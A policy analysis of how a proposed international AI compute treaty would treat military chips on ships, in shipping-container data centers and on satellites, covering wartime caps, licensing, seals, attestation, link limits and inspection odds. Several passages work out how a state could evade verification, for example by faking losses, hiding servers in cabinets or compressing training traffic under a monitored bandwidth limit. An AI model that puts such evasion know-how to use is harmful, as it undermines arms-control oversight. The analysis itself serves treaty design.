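The simplest wartime rule would keep the cap fixed and let the state replace proven losses one for one. This would keep a fleet at its permitted strength, but it would not help a navy that had to fit out extra ships. A more flexible rule could set a lower cap in peacetime and a higher one in war, such as 390 and 650. The state would have to announce the move to the higher cap and report more often while it applied. Under either rule, the yearly limit on new chips would need an exception for replacing proven losses.

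False claims of losses would do the most damage under generous replacement rules. A navy that reported ten ships lost with 160 H100s aboard, but kept the chips and drew replacements, would actually have 550 H100s. Its breakout time would fall from 30 days to 21, a serious but limited loss of warning. The 16-chip allowance for unproved losses would reduce the damage further.

The agreement would have to contain these rules from the start, because the Executive Council could not approve a wartime cap, accept a loss or settle a dispute if the United States and China were fighting each other. The text could also require a full recount within a fixed period after the fighting ends, perhaps 120 days, as for the first inventory in the draft. Any chips above the peacetime cap would then go to declared facilities. These rules would let a government use the chips it already had in a war without breaking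 the agreement, though they would not bind a government that had decided to leave.

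## Deciding how to treat data centers in shipping containers

A data center in a shipping container is hard to fit into an agreement. It can have several times the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft exempts, but it is not a fixed site, because a truck can take it away overnight. American companies already sell such containers to armed forces.

### What is for sale and what is in use

In July 2026, the American software company Palantir showed a container built by Armada that holds NVIDIA B300 chips, storage, network equipment and its own cooling. It can work without any outside connection. TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* reports that the companies have begun deploying these containers but nobody has independently confirmed how they perform in combat. In October, Palantir named Armada its first certified partner for modular data centers (Holloway 2026, *Palantir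 Names Armada Sovereign AI Infrastructure Partner*).

TechRadar does not report the number of chips. The best clue is Palantir's reference design for AI data centers, described in *Nvidia and Palantir unveil joint sovereign AI OS reference solution* (Pattanaik, 2026). The design uses servers with eight chips of the B300's generation for both training and inference. One such server provides about 27 H100-equivalents of compute, so a container with even one would exceed the limit.

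Armada calls its containers Galleons. The 20-foot Cruiser has three racks of computers and the 40-foot Triton has five, and customers choose the processors, according to Armada's *Galleon. Edge Computing, Redefined*. The US Navy tested a Galleon in 2025 during UNITAS, a multinational exercise, first on land and then aboard a warship. Armada (2025) reports that the Galleon ran Microsoft office services and a program that combined data from robotic craft and other sources. The test is good evidence that a container can work at sea, but not that this one held many AI chips.

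Anduril, a Californian defense company, sells a rival line called Menace, which it introduced in 2022 as a command center that troops could set up in about ten minutes (Defense News' *Anduril unveils Menace command and control center for austere bases* (2022)). The container version, Menace-I, has the best record of use. The company reports more than 50,000 operating hours in three years (ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026)). On June 30, 2026, Anduril and Amazon launched a version that contains Amazon's Outposts computer racks. Military units can order it through the Pentagon's cloud marketplace, and Anduril says forces in the Middle East are deploying Menace-I (DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026)).

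Menace-I's AI hardware is less clear. Anduril delivered a version with graphics processors in July 2025, according to ASDNews' *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale Processing to the Warfighter at the Tactical Edge*, but the company's release does not give the number. The Amazon racks may have no graphics processors, since AWS (2026) lists ordinary processors for the single-rack model that went on sale in September. AWS allows up to 26 kilowatts for an Outposts rack, enough for about 14 B300s if someone installed them.

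Armada's larger products barely qualify as containers. Leviathan, launched in July 2025, is a stack of modules with 576 AI chips. EdgeIR's *Armada secures $131M to scale modular AI data centers for edge deployment* describes it as a way to do distributed training and inference in contested places. Orion, from August 2026, has 2,880 chips in 40 racks and goes inside an existing building, so a drafter can treat it as part of that building (w.media, *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*, 2026).

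| Product | AI chips | Power | Evidence of military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Armada container | B300s, no figure | No figure | Companies say deployment has begun |
| Armada Cruiser or Triton | Customer's choice | No figure | Navy tested a Galleon of unstated size |
| Anduril Menace-I | Graphics processors in some, no figure | 9 to 26 kW for each Amazon rack | In use in the Middle East, according to Anduril |
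| Armada Leviathan | 576 | 2.2 MW | Advertised to armed forces |
| Armada Orion | 2,880 | 10 MW | None documented |

The best-documented European order is civilian. In August 2026, the Norwegian company Fossefall ordered five Leviathans, which Armada will build in Dublin and deliver by the end of March 2027 (Armada (2026)). There is little public evidence of a Chinese military equivalent, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which Scher and colleagues list among their examples of covered clusters, suggests that one would be bulkier than American systems. Its 384 Ascend chips fill 16 racks, one more than three Tritons hold, and provide roughly as much computing power as the Navy's machine in Monterey does in three racks. A limit on the number of containers would therefore favor the United States, and China would probably insist on counting computing power instead.

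### What one container could train

The number of chips in a typical military container has to be estimated. Armada said in 2025 that Leviathan had ten times the computing capacity of Triton. If both use the same type of chip, a Triton has about 58 chips, or roughly seven servers with eight chips each. A Cruiser with the same number of chips per rack would have about four servers.

The machine at the Naval Postgraduate School, described in *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, has 72 chips that are a slightly faster version of the B300. It draws about 135 kilowatts at peak, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip including the surrounding equipment. The table uses this per-chip figure to estimate the power of the smaller containers, before cooling. Training times assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their rated speed.

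| Machine | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 server | 8 | 27 | 15 kW | 6.4 days | 64 days | 21 months |
| Cruiser, four servers | 32 | 109 | 60 kW | 39 hours | 16 days | 161 days |
| Triton, seven servers | 56 | 191 | 105 kW | 22 hours | 9 days | 92 days |
| Monterey machine | 72 | 273 | 135 kW | 15 hours | 6 days | 64 days |
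| Leviathan with Monterey's chips | 576 | 2,180 | 2.2 MW | 2 hours | 19 hours | 8 days |

Using 4-bit numbers would cut each of these times to about a third. A single Triton is thus closer to the Navy's largest AI machine than to a ship's server. It also avoids the memory problems that make small exempt clusters poor at training. Even the four-server Cruiser has about 8,600 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 600 billion parameters.

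Heat is a tighter constraint than space. The Monterey machine fills three cabinets, and a Cruiser has three racks, but the machine also needs a closed loop of fluid to cool the chips and a second loop to carry the heat to the roof. A container holding that machine would need similar cooling equipment beside it.

Drafters should require registration of the chips rather than the container, because owners can replace the chips. Leviathan can supply about twice the power that 576 of the Monterey chips need, and Armada advertises its ability to run the latest chips. Replacing those 576 with NVIDIA's Rubin chips, at roughly nine H100-equivalents each, would raise the module's compute from 2,180 to about 5,200 H100-equivalents. A container could also hold too little compute to need permission. One of the 18 trays in the Monterey machine has four chips, 15.2 H100-equivalents and about 1,110 gigabytes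 of memory, just within both of the MIRI draft's limits. If a manufacturer sold that tray as a separate server, an army could install one in a container with radios and desks without needing permission.

### What it takes to join several

Suppose a state wants to combine ten Cruisers, each with four servers, into one training cluster of about 1,090 H100-equivalents. The figures below are rough estimates that assume the containers are already in the same country.

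| Task | What it takes | Time | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Ten trucks | 1 to 3 days | Ordinary military traffic |
| Power | About 750 kW with cooling; nearly 5,000 liters of diesel a day without a grid connection | Hours on a base with spare supply, days with new generators | Generators, cables and a fuel truck every day or two |
| Cooling | Each container's own units, with space between them for hot air | Hours | Steady heat on infrared images |
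| Network | One 64-port switch and 40 fiber cables, with one fast link for each server | 1 to 2 days | Almost nothing |
| Staff | A few network and AI engineers to configure the system and find faults | 3 to 7 days | Nothing |

The whole job would take one to two weeks. Anduril's claim that two people can set up a Menace-I in under ten minutes applies to a single container, whose makers have already installed and tested its racks. Joining ten separate systems takes longer because they have to work as one, and a single bad cable can slow all of them. Experienced staff could probably do the job faster.

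The cluster would then take 16 days to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A state could therefore gather scattered containers and train a banned model in about a month, well within the 90 days between updates to the MIRI draft's register.

From outside, the ten Cruisers would be hard to distinguish from a headquarters. The company's account of the Marines' Menace-I flight says Menace-I looked from a distance like any other grey shipping container. A camp for several hundred people can use as much power as the ten Cruisers. The MIRI agreement describes it as uncertain whether intelligence services could find a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A military base is a good place to hide one because containers, generators and guards are normal there.

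Leviathans would be much easier to notice. One running on diesel would burn about 14,000 liters a day. They also take longer to deploy. In its launch material, Armada promised first power-on within weeks, and Plautz (2025), in *These data centers can 'plug and play' into power plants*, also reported a set-up time of weeks. But Fossefall expects to wait up to seven months for delivery, and it is hiring local firms to prepare the site, install the modules and run them. Although this is fast for a data center, it is too slow for a force that moves every few days.

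### When a row of containers becomes a data center

Under the MIRI draft, a shipping container with a single eight-chip B300 server is already a covered cluster. A drafter who wants to let some containers travel therefore needs a second boundary to distinguish large deployed units from data centers housed in containers.

Three Cruisers with four servers each would be a sensible place to draw the boundary. Together they have about 330 H100-equivalents, more than the Monterey machine, which everyone treats as a fixed data center. But the rule should state the boundary in computing power, for example 250 H100-equivalents within one kilometer, because containers differ so much in how much they hold. One Leviathan far exceeds that amount, while nine containers with one B300 server each stay just under it.

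Above the boundary, the containers should count as a declared facility wherever they stand, and inspectors should have the same access as at any other data center. An army would object that a corps headquarters might need that much computing power for a few weeks. The headquarters could still get that power through reach-back. If the link is too unreliable, the army can spread the containers over several sites, as their makers recommend. The Washington Times quotes Tom Keane, Anduril's senior vice president of engineering, as saying that customers want several Menaces and will disperse them geographically.

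### Four ways to write the rule

The most natural approach is to treat every container above the unit limit as a covered cluster with a declared home site. The container would stay there under ordinary monitoring and leave only under stated conditions. Armed forces would object that a list of home sites is also a list of targets, and that they bought containers to avoid depending on known places. A state could reduce this risk by naming a dozen home sites and emptying them when it expected an attack, since containers stay there only between deployments. The greater weakness is that the home-site rule alone lets every container leave at once.

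A license for a fixed amount of deployed computing power would solve that problem. Unmonitored containers should count toward the total cap on exempt chips, since their chips are just as available for misuse as a ship's. With a cap of 390 H100-equivalents, a state could have three of the four-server Cruisers away at a time, or 14 containers with one server each, but either would leave almost nothing for ships. The cap would push armed forces toward smaller containers, which are also less dangerous to lose.

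Commanders would say that a cap set for peacetime is useless in a war. Keane told The Washington Times that damaged infrastructure in the Middle East had proved too hard to replace in the field, and a force that has lost its data centers may want dozens of containers quickly. The answer is to agree in advance on a higher wartime cap and on replacement of proven losses, and to keep monitored containers outside the cap. In peacetime the cap is less restrictive than it sounds. The US Army expects eight units of TITAN, its mobile system for processing intelligence, over 18 months (Lawrence (2026), in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). An army that bought AI containers at that pace would take more than two and a half years to fill a license for 14 small ones.

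A ban on joining containers would be easy to add to either rule, but it needs careful wording because armed forces have good reasons to connect them. Amazon's storage service copies images and other data between Menace systems, so a unit that loses one can carry on with another. Commanders would be right to reject a ban on all connections, because it would stop this copying. A narrower ban on splitting AI training among containers would still allow it, and no commander needs to split training that way in the field. However, inspectors would find the narrower ban hard to enforce. According to w.media, Armada's Bridge software already runs AI work on many chips across racks and sites, so a buyer may receive the software to join containers along with the containers themselves.

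The last approach is to require servers that cannot be linked into a larger cluster. A manufacturer could leave out the fast network ports and seal the server so that nobody can add them. Each B300 server normally has eight network ports that each carry 800 gigabits a second. A deployed container could work with far less bandwidth, since even video from a thousand drones takes only about 5 gigabits a second. Armed forces would complain about paying for special models and about being unable to repair a sealed server far from home. Manufacturers could reduce the cost by selling the same model to every member state, and crews could replace whole servers instead of repairing them.

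The technical objection to removing the fast ports is more serious. Low-communication training works over links of about one gigabit a second, which any useful container will have. By Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from adding sites, ten separate Cruisers would need about 1.6 times as much computation as a single cluster, so they would reach the Strict Threshold in 25 days instead of 16. Removing the fast ports would give other states nine more days and some protection against the training of very large models. That may be reason enough to leave the ports out of new containers, but not to allow more containers outside monitored facilities.

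A home site combined with a licensed total is the best basis for the rule. Inspectors can check it by counting chips before a container departs and after it returns, whereas the other two approaches depend on what a crew does in between.

### A container away for six months

The amount of compute allowed in a licensed container should depend on how long the container may be away. Four B300 servers running continuously would reach 10^24 FLOP in 161 days, which is less than a six-month deployment, while three would take 214 days. For example, an army might have a container with three servers (24 chips, or 82 H100-equivalents) and want to send it abroad from March 1 to August 31.

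In mid-February the army gives the Technical Body the 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft requires for a transfer. The army states the container's registered number, the number and type of chips, and the expected date of return, but not the destination. Inspectors at the home site count the chips and record their serial numbers. The Technical Body checks only that the state's total chips away from monitoring stay within its license, and it cannot refuse merely because a rival dislikes the deployment.

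The army would mainly object that two weeks' notice could reveal an operation. It could avoid this by giving notice for a group of containers at the start of the year and sending some of them out on routine exercises, so that a departure would reveal little. In an emergency, it could move a container first and report afterwards, which the draft already allows for transfers made for safety or security reasons. The license would still apply, so the state could not use the emergency clause to release more computing power than it was allowed.

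On March 1 the container's status in the register changes from "home" to "deployed", and the state's exempt total rises by 82. In updates due every 90 days, the army confirms the number of chips but not their location. If a second container arrives at the same airfield, the two may exchange data, but their combined computing power counts toward the threshold for a data center.

The rule only loosely limits what the crew could do in secret. In 184 days the three servers could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a little below the Strict Threshold. In three weeks they could pass the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. One server could do so in nine weeks, so any useful B300 container could break this limit during a six-month absence. Only some check on how the chips are used could prevent that. If 4-bit training becomes normal, the largest container that stays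 below the Strict Threshold shrinks from three servers to one.

In August the commander asks to keep the container until December. A three-month extension would keep it away for more than 214 days, so the army should have to bring it home or let inspectors count and examine the chips at an agreed place, such as an ally's port. The army might prefer to send a replacement and bring the first container back. This would keep the unit supplied but would not interrupt a secret training run, because the crew could copy the unfinished model to the new container in minutes. The limit on total compute away is therefore more important than the limit on how long any one container is away.

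When the container returns, inspectors match the 24 serial numbers and put the chips back under monitoring, and the exempt total falls by 82 H100-equivalents. If a server is missing, the state has to account for it as it would for a loss from a ship. If the container is late and the army has no extension, the 82 should stay on the total, and the state should not be allowed to send out another container until this one returns or the state proves it was lost. The agreement should make that penalty automatic, because the United States or China could otherwise veto it in the Executive Council.

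## Checking mobile hardware without revealing where forces are

Inspectors who count a container's chips when it leaves and when it returns learn little about the months in between. They want to know where the chips are and how they are being used, but a commander has good reasons to hide both. An enemy that knows a ship's position can target it more easily, and a jump in the ship's computing load might show that the crew is preparing for action. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the evidence that a state is complying can also make the state less secure.

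The dispute over location is easier to settle than it looks. Inspectors need a data center's address because they have to go there, but for chips at sea they mainly need to know which state is responsible for each chip and that the state can produce it when asked. Harack and colleagues call this a "logical" location. A navy could declare that a chip with a certain serial number belongs to its exempt fleet without saying where the chip is. No similar method works for verifying how a chip is used, because proving what it computes usually requires showing someone the computation.

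### From the factory to the ship and back

Under the MIRI draft, monitoring starts at the factory, when manufacturers fabricate a chip's processor and memory, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until installation in a declared cluster. For an exempt chip, the last step would be delivery to a military depot. Inspectors can also verify the identity of some chips. Each H100, for example, contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign a random message from an inspector, and no other chip can produce the same signature unless someone has copied the key.

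Registration at the factory shows how many new chips the armed forces have received without revealing where they went. It doesn't cover the millions of chips made before the agreement, which states would have to declare and inspectors would have to count separately. It also can't show that a chip does only what its maker says. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to check them all without destroying the chip.

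The best time to inspect a server closely is before installation, when it does not have to be aboard the ship. Inspectors could open it at a depot, count the chips, record their serial numbers and examine the network ports. Harack and colleagues propose joint facilities for this work, since each side might suspect the other of altering hardware it examined alone. A navy would still dislike foreign engineers handling a computer that will later process its sonar data, so its own technicians could handle it while the inspectors watched and gave directions. This check shows what went into the server, but not what software the crew loads afterwards or whether it adds a second server.

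Numbered seals can help show whether hardware has changed since that inspection. A seal is a tag, wire or film that should show a mark if anyone removes and replaces it. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. On a ship, one seal could close the server's case and others could cover its unused ports. If the seals are intact when the ship returns, inspectors have good evidence that nobody added, removed or rewired chips inside the server.

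Salt water, vibration and battle damage can also break a seal, and a crew must be able to replace a failed part. The rule could let the crew break any seal when necessary, as long as they keep the pieces, record the reason and accept an inspection at the next suitable port.

While chips are in service, inspectors can visit a few randomly chosen ships and depots to check whether the chips' locations match the navy's records. Inspectors cannot reach ships at sea, so a navy could keep a suspicious one away from port. Requiring each equipped ship to be available for inspection at least once a year, or less often for ships on unusually long deployments, would limit this.

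When the hardware returns, inspectors can compare its serial numbers and seals with their records. This confirms that the hardware came back unchanged, but not what the crew did with it. Harack and colleagues describe a possible remedy. The hardware keeps a log of its work and computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the log. The navy hands over the fingerprints soon after the work, perhaps in daily or weekly batches, and keeps the log. Even years later, software at a neutral facility could check the log against the fingerprints and look for signs of training. If anyone had altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprints.

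A ship that keeps radio silence could deliver its fingerprints when it docks, although the delay would give the crew more time to falsify the log. A full record of several months' work might be too large to store. A shorter log, such as the number of operations each hour, would be easier to keep and reveal less about the ship's mission, but it would be weaker evidence.

### How START I counted missiles on trucks

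The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. Such a missile is likely to survive an attack only if the enemy cannot find it, but each side wanted to know how many the other had. Under the START I agreement of 1991, each side revealed exactly how many launchers it had but only roughly where they were (US State Department, *START Treaty*).

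Each road-mobile launcher was based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometers, which could hold no more than ten launchers and no more garages than those launchers needed. The restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of England, where the launchers could move around. They could leave the deployment area only to relocate or for an operational dispersal, when a government scattered its forces in a crisis. A relocation could take up to 25 days, and no more than 15 percent of the launchers, or five if that was more, could be outside restricted areas for relocation at once.

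When the declared data changed, a state had to tell the other side what had changed, where and when. For mobile missiles, the US State Department's *Notification Protocol* also required the missile's unique identifier, a code that let inspectors tell one missile from another. The two governments did not publish these identifiers. A state could stop sending notices during an operational dispersal, so it did not have to report on its missiles when it most needed to hide them.

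Each side did some of the counting by satellite. Up to seven times a year, one side could ask the other to display launchers at chosen restricted areas. Within 12 hours, the owner had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them.

The treaty's limits also applied to new missiles as soon as they left the production plant, and inspectors permanently monitored certain plants from outside under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The method came from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Scher and colleagues describe how INF inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, without entering the plant.

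Two of START's counting rules would suit chips especially well. The treaty counted each launch canister as containing a missile from the time it left the loading plant until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. A sealed server case could likewise count as full until inspectors saw it empty, so they would not have to open it each time. The treaty also counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, whether it did or not. An AI agreement could count each equipped ship as carrying the full 16 H100-equivalents, which would hide how many it really had. But under a cap of 390, the navy could then equip only 24 ships, even if some needed just four chips.

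### The cruise missiles that START left out

Controls on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships and submarines were much weaker. The Soviet Union wanted to include these missiles in START, but the United States refused. Instead, each government promised to declare every year the largest number it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and never to deploy more than 880. These promises were politically but not legally binding, and they covered only missiles aboard vessels, with no limit on the number in storage. The limit of 880 was also higher than any stock the United States had or planned.

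A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, gives two reasons for the refusal, that the missiles were not strategic weapons and that limits on them were "inherently unverifiable". It does not mention a refusal to allow inspections aboard ships, but such inspections would have been awkward for the US Navy, whose policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. Within about two months of the signing, both presidents announced that they would take these missiles off their ships, so the declarations were never seriously tested.

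A ship's chips are physically more like the cruise missiles than the truck-mounted missiles, because they are small and sit below deck, where satellites cannot see them. Displays to satellites would be useless, and few navies would agree to keep warships inside a deployment area. But most of START's other rules can work without anyone knowing where a ship is, including factory monitoring, unique identifiers, counting rules and the suspension of notices in a crisis.

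Chips also avoid part of the cruise missile problem. Nuclear and conventional versions of a cruise missile could look alike from outside, so counting missiles did not show how many were nuclear. A limit on computing power applies to every AI chip, so counting the chips is enough. START's treatment of mobile missiles is therefore the better model for counting chips. If navies refuse all inspection of shipboard hardware, drafters may have to settle for something like the cruise missile declarations, which published a number too high to restrict anyone.

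### Devices that could do some of the checking

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work, but much of that hardware is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. The table compares five mechanisms that might suit deployed units.

| Option | What it does | Readiness in 2026 | Under radio silence | Could it stop chips in combat? |
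|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be | Software for data centers | Fails | Only if a missed reply triggers a shutdown |
| Time-limited license | Lets a chip run fully for a set period or amount of work | Secure versions need development | Works until it expires | Yes, unless expiry only raises a flag |
| Fixed set | Lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips | Would probably need new hardware | Works | No, but repairs are harder |
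| Link limit | Caps the data that servers can exchange | Small software prototype | Works | No, but it could delay data |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Shows whether someone has opened the case | Seals in wide use, AI enclosures unproven | Works if inspectors read it later | No |

To check a chip's location, an inspector's computer sends it a random message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies through optical fiber within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 100 kilometers away. NVIDIA said in late 2025 that it was building optional software to help data center owners track their chips, including roughly where they are.

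Inspectors can learn little about a ship's location from this method. A reply through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, long enough for light to travel 75,000 kilometers and back, so the chip could be almost anywhere the satellite reaches. A more precise method would reveal the ship's position to a rival. But the check could be useful for chips in depots, whose locations are not secret. A computer near the depot could send them a request every night, and the records would have to list any chip that did not respond as deployed or broken.

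A chip with a time-limited license runs at full capacity only while it has a valid, signed permission. An offline license needs no constant connection, so a submarine could load one before a patrol and stay silent until it returned. Harack and colleagues note that the state being inspected could issue the licenses itself, as long as the inspectors could see that it was following the rules. A late renewal could lead to an inspection but would not prove cheating, because chips also fail for ordinary reasons.

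An expired license could shut down a ship's sonar analysis during a battle, so a navy would much more readily accept a counter that records how much computation a chip does but never stops it. The counter could also distinguish ordinary use from large-scale training without revealing what the ship was doing. Sixteen H100s running language models at 5 percent of their rated speed for eight months perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. An allowance of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be about three times that amount and half of the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models. If the ship used more, the navy would have to explain why when the ship returned. Sonar analysis might need a larger allowance, which would weaken the check.

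Reliable counters do not yet exist. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari points out that its counters are meant for finding faults and that software on the chip can access them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip and take up less than 1 percent of its area. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to reach users. If work began in 2026, counters would become widespread sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

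A manufacturer could build chips in fixed sets, which exchange data quickly within the set but cannot easily form fast links with chips outside it. This needs no radio contact and cannot switch anything off. It would also slow a breakout, because a state that took 4,800 exempt chips ashore in sets of eight would have 600 separate groups instead of one large cluster. The groups could still use low-communication training over an ordinary network, so fixed sets work best if that network is limited too. Crews would object that they could not replace a failed chip with just any spare and might have to change the whole set.

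**Link limits.** The best evidence on link limits comes from a July 2026 test. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each to find out whether capping it could block training but still allow inference. MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised the project.

The servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during ordinary training of two language models. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. The proposed limit was one megabyte a second, with another alarm if the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour. Another test used DiLoCo, the low-communication method, with 500 steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, so the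 monitor still detected them.

That result is less reassuring because newer methods compress each exchange. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 270 megabytes. A ship that sent one every 38 minutes, the training interval in INTELLECT-1, would average 120 kilobytes a second. It could stay below the proposed limit by spreading out each update, and it would send well under 2 gigabytes an hour. A limit of about 50 kilobytes a second would slow this training considerably and still leave enough bandwidth for text, but not for image generation at the tested rate.

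Sensors create the opposite problem, because the sonar array described earlier produces 10 megabytes a second, ten times the proposed limit. A rule for ships should therefore cap the data leaving the AI server but not the sensor data entering it. Joint training would still be difficult because each participant has to send updates, which the cap would limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the weaknesses of their approach. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machine, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. They did not test reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication. No link limit can stop training inside a single server. A military version would need a separate device in a sealed case between the server and the ship's network. Amodo, which they cite, has built a prototype that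 puts the limit on a network processor. Navies could probably accept a device that only slows outgoing data, particularly if the crew could bypass it in an emergency by breaking a seal.

**Tamper-evident enclosures.** Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a container of AI hardware, seal it and fit it with sensors. The owner could then take it anywhere and pass the sensor readings through its own network to hide where they came from. Readings of sound or electromagnetic signals might still reveal the location, so the sensors would have to be coarse or well shielded.

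They also suggest that an enclosure which loses contact for a set time should automatically return for inspection. Under that rule, every submarine on patrol would have to come home. A ship needs a passive enclosure that inspectors read after the voyage, even though they would learn of tampering months late. Ansari argues that such hardware should reveal tampering but need not prevent it. The IAEA's seals work the same way. This standard is sensible for a navy, because its engineers could open almost any enclosure given enough time.

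The MIRI draft goes further than any of these options by including "remote deactivation capabilities" in its list of possible verification methods. The Executive Council could use them to disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The United States and China would both have to agree to disable the chips, but each navy would worry that the other might find a way to send the signal by itself. Each would almost certainly refuse to take such chips into combat. The final text should exclude deployed hardware from this provision.

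### Satellites

The locations of satellites are seldom secret, because governments and amateurs track most of them with radar and telescopes. But inspectors cannot reach satellites in orbit to count their chips, so they have to make any physical check before launch.

A government will not want foreigners to examine a spy satellite's cameras, so inspectors could count the AI chips that enter and leave the assembly hall and assume that the rest are on the satellite. This is harder than watching a missile plant because an AI chip fits in a bag. Alternatively, they could inspect and seal the satellite's computer before it enters the hall. The owner would then cover everything else and show them the seal again just before technicians closed the satellite.

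After launch, the size of a satellite's solar panels gives a rough upper limit on its computing power. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and good panels turn about 30 percent of that into electricity. The Monterey machine needs half a kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, so 16 H100-equivalents would need about 8 kilowatts, or 20 square meters of panels in constant sunlight. A satellite with much smaller panels could not run a covered cluster of such chips continuously. Large panels would not show that a satellite carries such a cluster, because radar and communications equipment also need a lot of power.

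Checking what the chips do is harder, since operators can send a satellite new software at any time. Remote attestation, in which the hardware uses its secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running, could help. On the ground, a state could attack the hardware to extract or misuse the key, and NVIDIA does not claim that attestation on its H100 generation can resist sophisticated physical attacks. In orbit, the owner can't easily reach the hardware, so attestation should be more trustworthy on a satellite than on a ship, provided inspectors examined the computer properly and nobody copied its key before launch.

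The agreement could therefore allow satellites up to the unit limit if inspectors count their chips before launch. It could require attestation from anything larger, including groups of satellites joined by fast laser links. An orbital data center is in regular contact with the ground, so attestation would add little work for its owner. A military imaging satellite could send its replies through its owner's ground stations. But if a satellite failed to reply, inspectors could do little except keep counting its chips against the state's total.

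### Inspecting a destroyer in port

Suppose a navy has a cap of 390 H100-equivalents and has put 16 H100s on each of 24 ships. It has given the Technical Body a sealed list of the chips on each ship. Inspectors choose an entry at random, and the navy tells them which ship the entry describes. If the ship is at sea, the inspectors wait until it reaches port. If it is a destroyer already in port, the navy has one hour to stop equipment from leaving the ship, as long as the INF Treaty allowed for restricting movement at an inspection site.

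The crew covers other equipment along the route and takes the inspectors to the AI server. They open the ship's entry in the list, compare all 16 serial numbers, have each chip sign a random message and check the seals. This might take a few hours, and the inspectors would not need to see what the server had been running.

Visits like this are good at finding missing chips. A navy that wanted a hundred H100s for a hidden building, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in about four months, would have to strip at least seven of the 24 ships. If inspectors visit six ships, the chance that they miss all seven is

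17/24 × 16/23 × 15/22 × 14/21 × 13/20 × 12/19 ≈ 0.09.

Six visits give a 91 percent chance of finding a stripped ship. If the navy took a few chips from every ship, the first visit would reveal the missing chips. The navy could not pass inspection by rushing one set of chips from ship to ship ahead of the inspectors, because the serial numbers would not match the sealed list.

Extra chips are much harder to find. Suppose the destroyer has 120 cabinets large enough for an AI server, and two of them hold undeclared servers with eight H100s each. If inspectors open n cabinets at random, the chance that they miss both servers is

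(120 − n)/120 × (119 − n)/119.

The table gives the number they would have to open to have a stated chance of finding at least one.

| Cabinets with hidden servers | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 108 | 114 |
| 2 | 35 | 82 | 93 |
| 6 | 13 | 38 | 47 |

A navy is unlikely to let inspectors open 82 cabinets, many of them full of radar and encryption equipment. Inspectors could narrow the search by checking which cabinets have enough power and cooling for a server with eight H100s, which draws up to about 10 kilowatts. If only 20 cabinets did, opening 14 of them would give the same 90 percent chance.

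Inspectors could also spread the search across the fleet. To double its exempt stock, the navy would have to hide two servers on each of about 24 ships. If it has 300 ships, opening 30 cabinets on each of 62 randomly chosen ships would give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one hidden server. START I involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, so searching 62 ships is plausible, but navies would resist such searches far more than a count of declared chips. Inspectors also have a better chance of catching extra chips as they leave the factory than in a locked cabinet below deck.
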